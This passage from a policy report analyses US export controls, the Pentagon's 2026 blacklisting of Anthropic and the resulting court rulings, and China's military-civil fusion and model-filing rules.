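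The controls therefore probably increased China's effort to become self-reliant, but it is unproven that they sped up the results. In the simple model of a lead, they reduced what China could borrow (*k*) and increased its own work (*r*). By mid-2026 the shortage of chips was still holding Chinese developers back. The balance could change once Chinese factories can make good chips in large numbers, and by then relaxing the controls would win back few customers.

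### Foreign reactions to the June order

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three foreign releases as responses to the order on Anthropic. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June and promoted it as something customers could download and use across borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model the next day. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

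The order cannot have led to the creation of the first two models, because training and testing a leading model takes more than a day, and building even a modest one on Alibaba's Qwen, as Rio did, takes more than two. At most, the order affected their timing and marketing. Sakana's slogan is clearly a reaction to American controls, but writing a new slogan takes much less time than developing a model.

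The larger shift towards Chinese models also began earlier. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of the traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the use of the top models in 2026. Their low price is an obvious explanation. The figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had started building national models on Qwen before June 2026, so the order only strengthened an existing argument for using Chinese models.

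James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, says that European and Asian customers now seek less erratic suppliers, but he gives no figures. He also thinks the order denied China very little, because China says it has programmes that find software flaws about as well as Mythos. The Kimi K3 results do not support this claim for China's open models, though a Chinese agency may have something better that it has not disclosed.

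The order gave foreign customers a new reason to distrust American suppliers. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post encouraging customers worldwide to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Europe decided to build Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, although the United States had never shut off its GPS signal. Foreign users of Fable 5 did lose service, for 18 days, and Chinese alternatives cost them far less than building a satellite system.

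## Observed relations between governments and AI suppliers in the United States and China

The armed forces of the United States and China both depend on private developers for much of their AI. The US government mostly gets what it wants from these companies through contracts, although in 2026 it blacklisted one that refused its terms. The Chinese government checks models before the public can use them and owns stakes in some developers, but lets them release open-weight models.

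### Why companies sign or stay away

Ordinary Pentagon contracts follow many federal rules on accounting, competition and paperwork that few commercial customers would ask for. An "other transaction" is an agreement that avoids most of those rules. The two sides can negotiate almost all the terms, including ownership, and the Pentagon can pay for a prototype before deciding whether to buy more. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed such an agreement in 2025, worth up to $200 million per company.

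Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. Respondents generally considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite how it buys. They wanted quick awards and contracts that let them work on the problem with the customer and change the product during the work. Bowne, a military lawyer, concludes that the Pentagon could attract more AI companies by making more use of agreements known as "other transactions". Companies that had already ruled out military work may have been less willing to take part, so the industry as a whole could be less interested in working with the Pentagon than the respondents were.

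Intellectual property is a common obstacle. Under the standard rules, the Pentagon's rights to technology a company develops for it depend on who paid for the development. If the government paid for everything, it can generally pass the result to anyone, including the company's competitors, but its rights are much narrower if the company paid. These rules are awkward to apply to AI because a company may spend billions of its own on a model and then adapt it with the Army's drone footage. The Army would want to be able to hire someone else to maintain the system, but the company would not want a competitor to get its most valuable work.

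Data restrictions can also deter companies from working with the Pentagon. Developers often improve their products by studying how customers use them, which the Pentagon will not allow for classified work.

Terms of use cause the opposite problem, because here the supplier restricts the customer.

### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon evidently did not see these prohibitions as a security problem at first, since it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance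 after 18 months of checks.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, concerning lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

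Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

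Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that officials later narrowed the ban to cover only work on defence contracts. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "we are very close here".

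### Two designations and two rulings

Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which Michael took as a sign that the company might cut off its software. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call in real time to request an exception to one of the company's restrictions.

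The evidence for sabotage was weak. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The company therefore had no technical means of enforcing its written restrictions.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) is the source for the second ruling.

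| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law from 2010 | Federal supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish the company for public criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
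| Result | Court set the designation aside | Court upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law, but that Anthropic's motives did not matter under the broader one. The court also addressed the argument that Anthropic could not alter a model already in use, saying that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

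That is the government's best argument, because a supplier's power over an AI customer comes mostly from its control of the next model. But the argument applies equally to OpenAI and Google, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same treatment.

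On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The second designation remains in effect in the meantime.

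### What the Pentagon gained

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted the use of its models for "any lawful purpose" but said it could install technical guardrails, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI amended the agreement to add a promise that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. By May, Google was among the eight companies with agreements for classified networks, despite protests by its staff.

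"The whole industry agrees," Michael said, "except for one," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won't be DOD vendor*. OpenAI's amendment suggests that the agreement was less complete than Michael claimed. The public cannot check because, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about guardrails in these contracts.

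Until early 2026 Claude was the only model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work, and Michael told the department's leaders that they were dangerously dependent on one company (Fortune (2026)). Having several suppliers greatly reduces that danger and gives the government more control without reducing its access to expertise.

But the Pentagon could have signed up more suppliers without blacklisting Anthropic. The California court stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy from whomever it liked. The designation also punished Anthropic, which probably made other companies less willing to insist on restrictions of their own. Joel Thayer, who defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), objects that an armed force cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to end a contract, but a much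 weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for the Pentagon.

The dispute was about what the American military could do with Claude, and the company kept selling Claude to the public throughout, so none of this limited proliferation.

### What the Pentagon lost

The clearest losses were temporary. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that military users and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, had to rebuild the parts that relied on Claude. One contractor expected military approval of the new systems to take 12 to 18 months.

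Users also had to learn a new model's weaknesses. The researcher Lauren Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones (Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

The Pentagon moved the deadline for removing Claude from late August to 29 September. According to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the replacement was complete and had no operational impact. Palantir sells Maven, so it has a commercial interest in saying that the product did not get worse. Still, the replacement took seven months, much less time than the contractor predicted, which suggests that one leading model can replace another fairly well.

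Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was harder to replace. Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using it in April despite the blacklist. Business Today's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber model* (2026) reported that in May the Pentagon itself was deploying it to find and fix software flaws across government systems. Officials evidently wanted to keep Anthropic's model where it was clearly ahead, though they were prepared to do without the company where others could do the same job.

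Any longer-term loss would come from companies deciding that the Pentagon is too risky a customer. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says the appeals ruling leaves contractors more uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). None of the eight companies is known to have withdrawn, but there would be no record of start-ups that decided not to bid.

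One of the eight, Reflection, makes open-weight models. The Pentagon cannot lose access to these models, but every other army can get them too. Greater control over how the Pentagon uses a model can therefore mean less control over who else gets it.

### Military-civil fusion as policy and practice

China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to move technology in both directions between the armed forces and the civilian economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became head of a new commission to direct it. American officials often describe it as a system in which any Chinese company must hand over whatever the army wants. China has laws that could support such demands, including a 2017 law that obliges organisations to assist intelligence work.

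The Chinese army buys a lot of its AI much as the Pentagon does, by advertising for suppliers. For its 2025 paper *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, CSET examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of them were companies that reported no state ownership, and about two-thirds of those companies were founded in 2010 or later. State-owned defence groups were still among the biggest suppliers.

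*China's Military AI Wish List* (CSET, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public requests for proposals from the Chinese army. The requests cover a wide range of uses, including software to help commanders make decisions and ways of combining data from many sensors.

These studies show that military-civil fusion exists in practice. They also make it look more voluntary, since a small company that answers an advertisement is choosing to sell. But the records leave out secret purchases, which probably include some of the most important ones, and a request for a drone swarm doesn't show that anyone built one.

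In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese army and its suppliers, and accused the company of willingly helping them. The records alone cannot prove willing help, because suppliers can use DeepSeek's published weights without asking the company.

DeepSeek's licence for the original version of its V3 model prohibited military use "in any way", which was formally a much broader restriction than Anthropic's two. In early 2025 the company switched to a standard licence with no such ban. DeepSeek and the army had no public dispute over the old licence, perhaps because the company could not have enforced it.

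### State stakes and the filing of models

The Chinese state owns shares in technology companies for at least two reasons, influence and investment. To gain influence, a state-backed company bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, in 2021 and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. People call such holdings "golden shares" because they carry far more power than their size suggests. As an investment, funds linked to the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) into the developer now called Z.ai in March 2025.

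Adam Thierer objected that state shareholding would let officials choose the winners. Competition among China's cities and provinces reduces this problem somewhat. If officials in Hangzhou back the wrong company, those in Beijing or Shanghai may back a better one. DeepSeek rose to prominence with money from its founder's hedge fund and no known state investment.

Since August 2023, developers have also had to file a model with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public in a service that could influence public opinion. The authorities had registered 302 models by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI counts far fewer notable Chinese models, which suggests that most of the registered models are far from the frontier.

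The tests mainly cover a model's answers to users. Official guidelines from 2024 require a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, many of them political. They also require it to refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of acceptable questions, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

Filing can delay a release. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until the end of August. The process has since become routine, with hundreds of services completing it in a single year. The rule also exempts models that a company does not offer to the public, so researchers can experiment without approval.

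### Why control at home goes with release abroad

China has made fast progress in AI under strong state control, partly because the controls restrict things other than the research itself. A company cannot let its chatbot discuss certain events in Chinese history, but it can try any training method it likes. It can also draw on a large pool of Chinese-trained researchers, public investment and what American companies publish. The controls may still have slowed progress, but not enough to cancel out these advantages.

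Publishing weights makes commercial sense for a company like Moonshot or DeepSeek. A bank in Singapore may not want to send its data to a server in China, but it can run a Chinese model on its own computers. The bank also supplies the chips, which Chinese developers are short of. A company behind the frontier also gives away less by publishing than the leader would.

The Chinese government gains influence when foreign companies build on Chinese models, and it has promoted open-source software in its national plans since 2021. Foreign armies, including those of countries that China might one day fight, can use the same models. The government seems to accept this, or at least has not treated it as a reason to stop promoting open-source software.

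China does try to keep other technology at home. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing began to require a licence to export some AI technology, including systems that recommend content to users. It also reportedly limits AI experts' travel. Beijing could extend its export controls to model weights if it decided that the models were too valuable to share. Some companies are becoming less open anyway. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but withheld those of Qwen3-Max in 2025.

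The filing rule is therefore weak evidence about whether China wants to limit proliferation. It protects the government's control over public debate at home, and a model that passes the test can still help someone abroad break into a computer network. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, was meant to keep two models from foreigners.

### What two countries can and cannot show

China's experience disproves the strongest version of the critics' claim, that an AI industry cannot advance quickly under tight state control. Chinese developers might still have moved faster with less control. America's lead does not prove that looser control works better, because the two countries also differ in their access to chips, their investors and their courts.

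"Control" also means different things in the two countries. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, criticise the government in public, and win in one court while losing in another. A Chinese company that openly refused the army would have much less protection, so the absence of such disputes in China may mean companies agree with the army or are afraid to object.

Comparisons within one country would be more informative. A researcher could compare Chinese developers whose filings took months with similar ones whose filings took weeks, and see which group released better models over the next few years.
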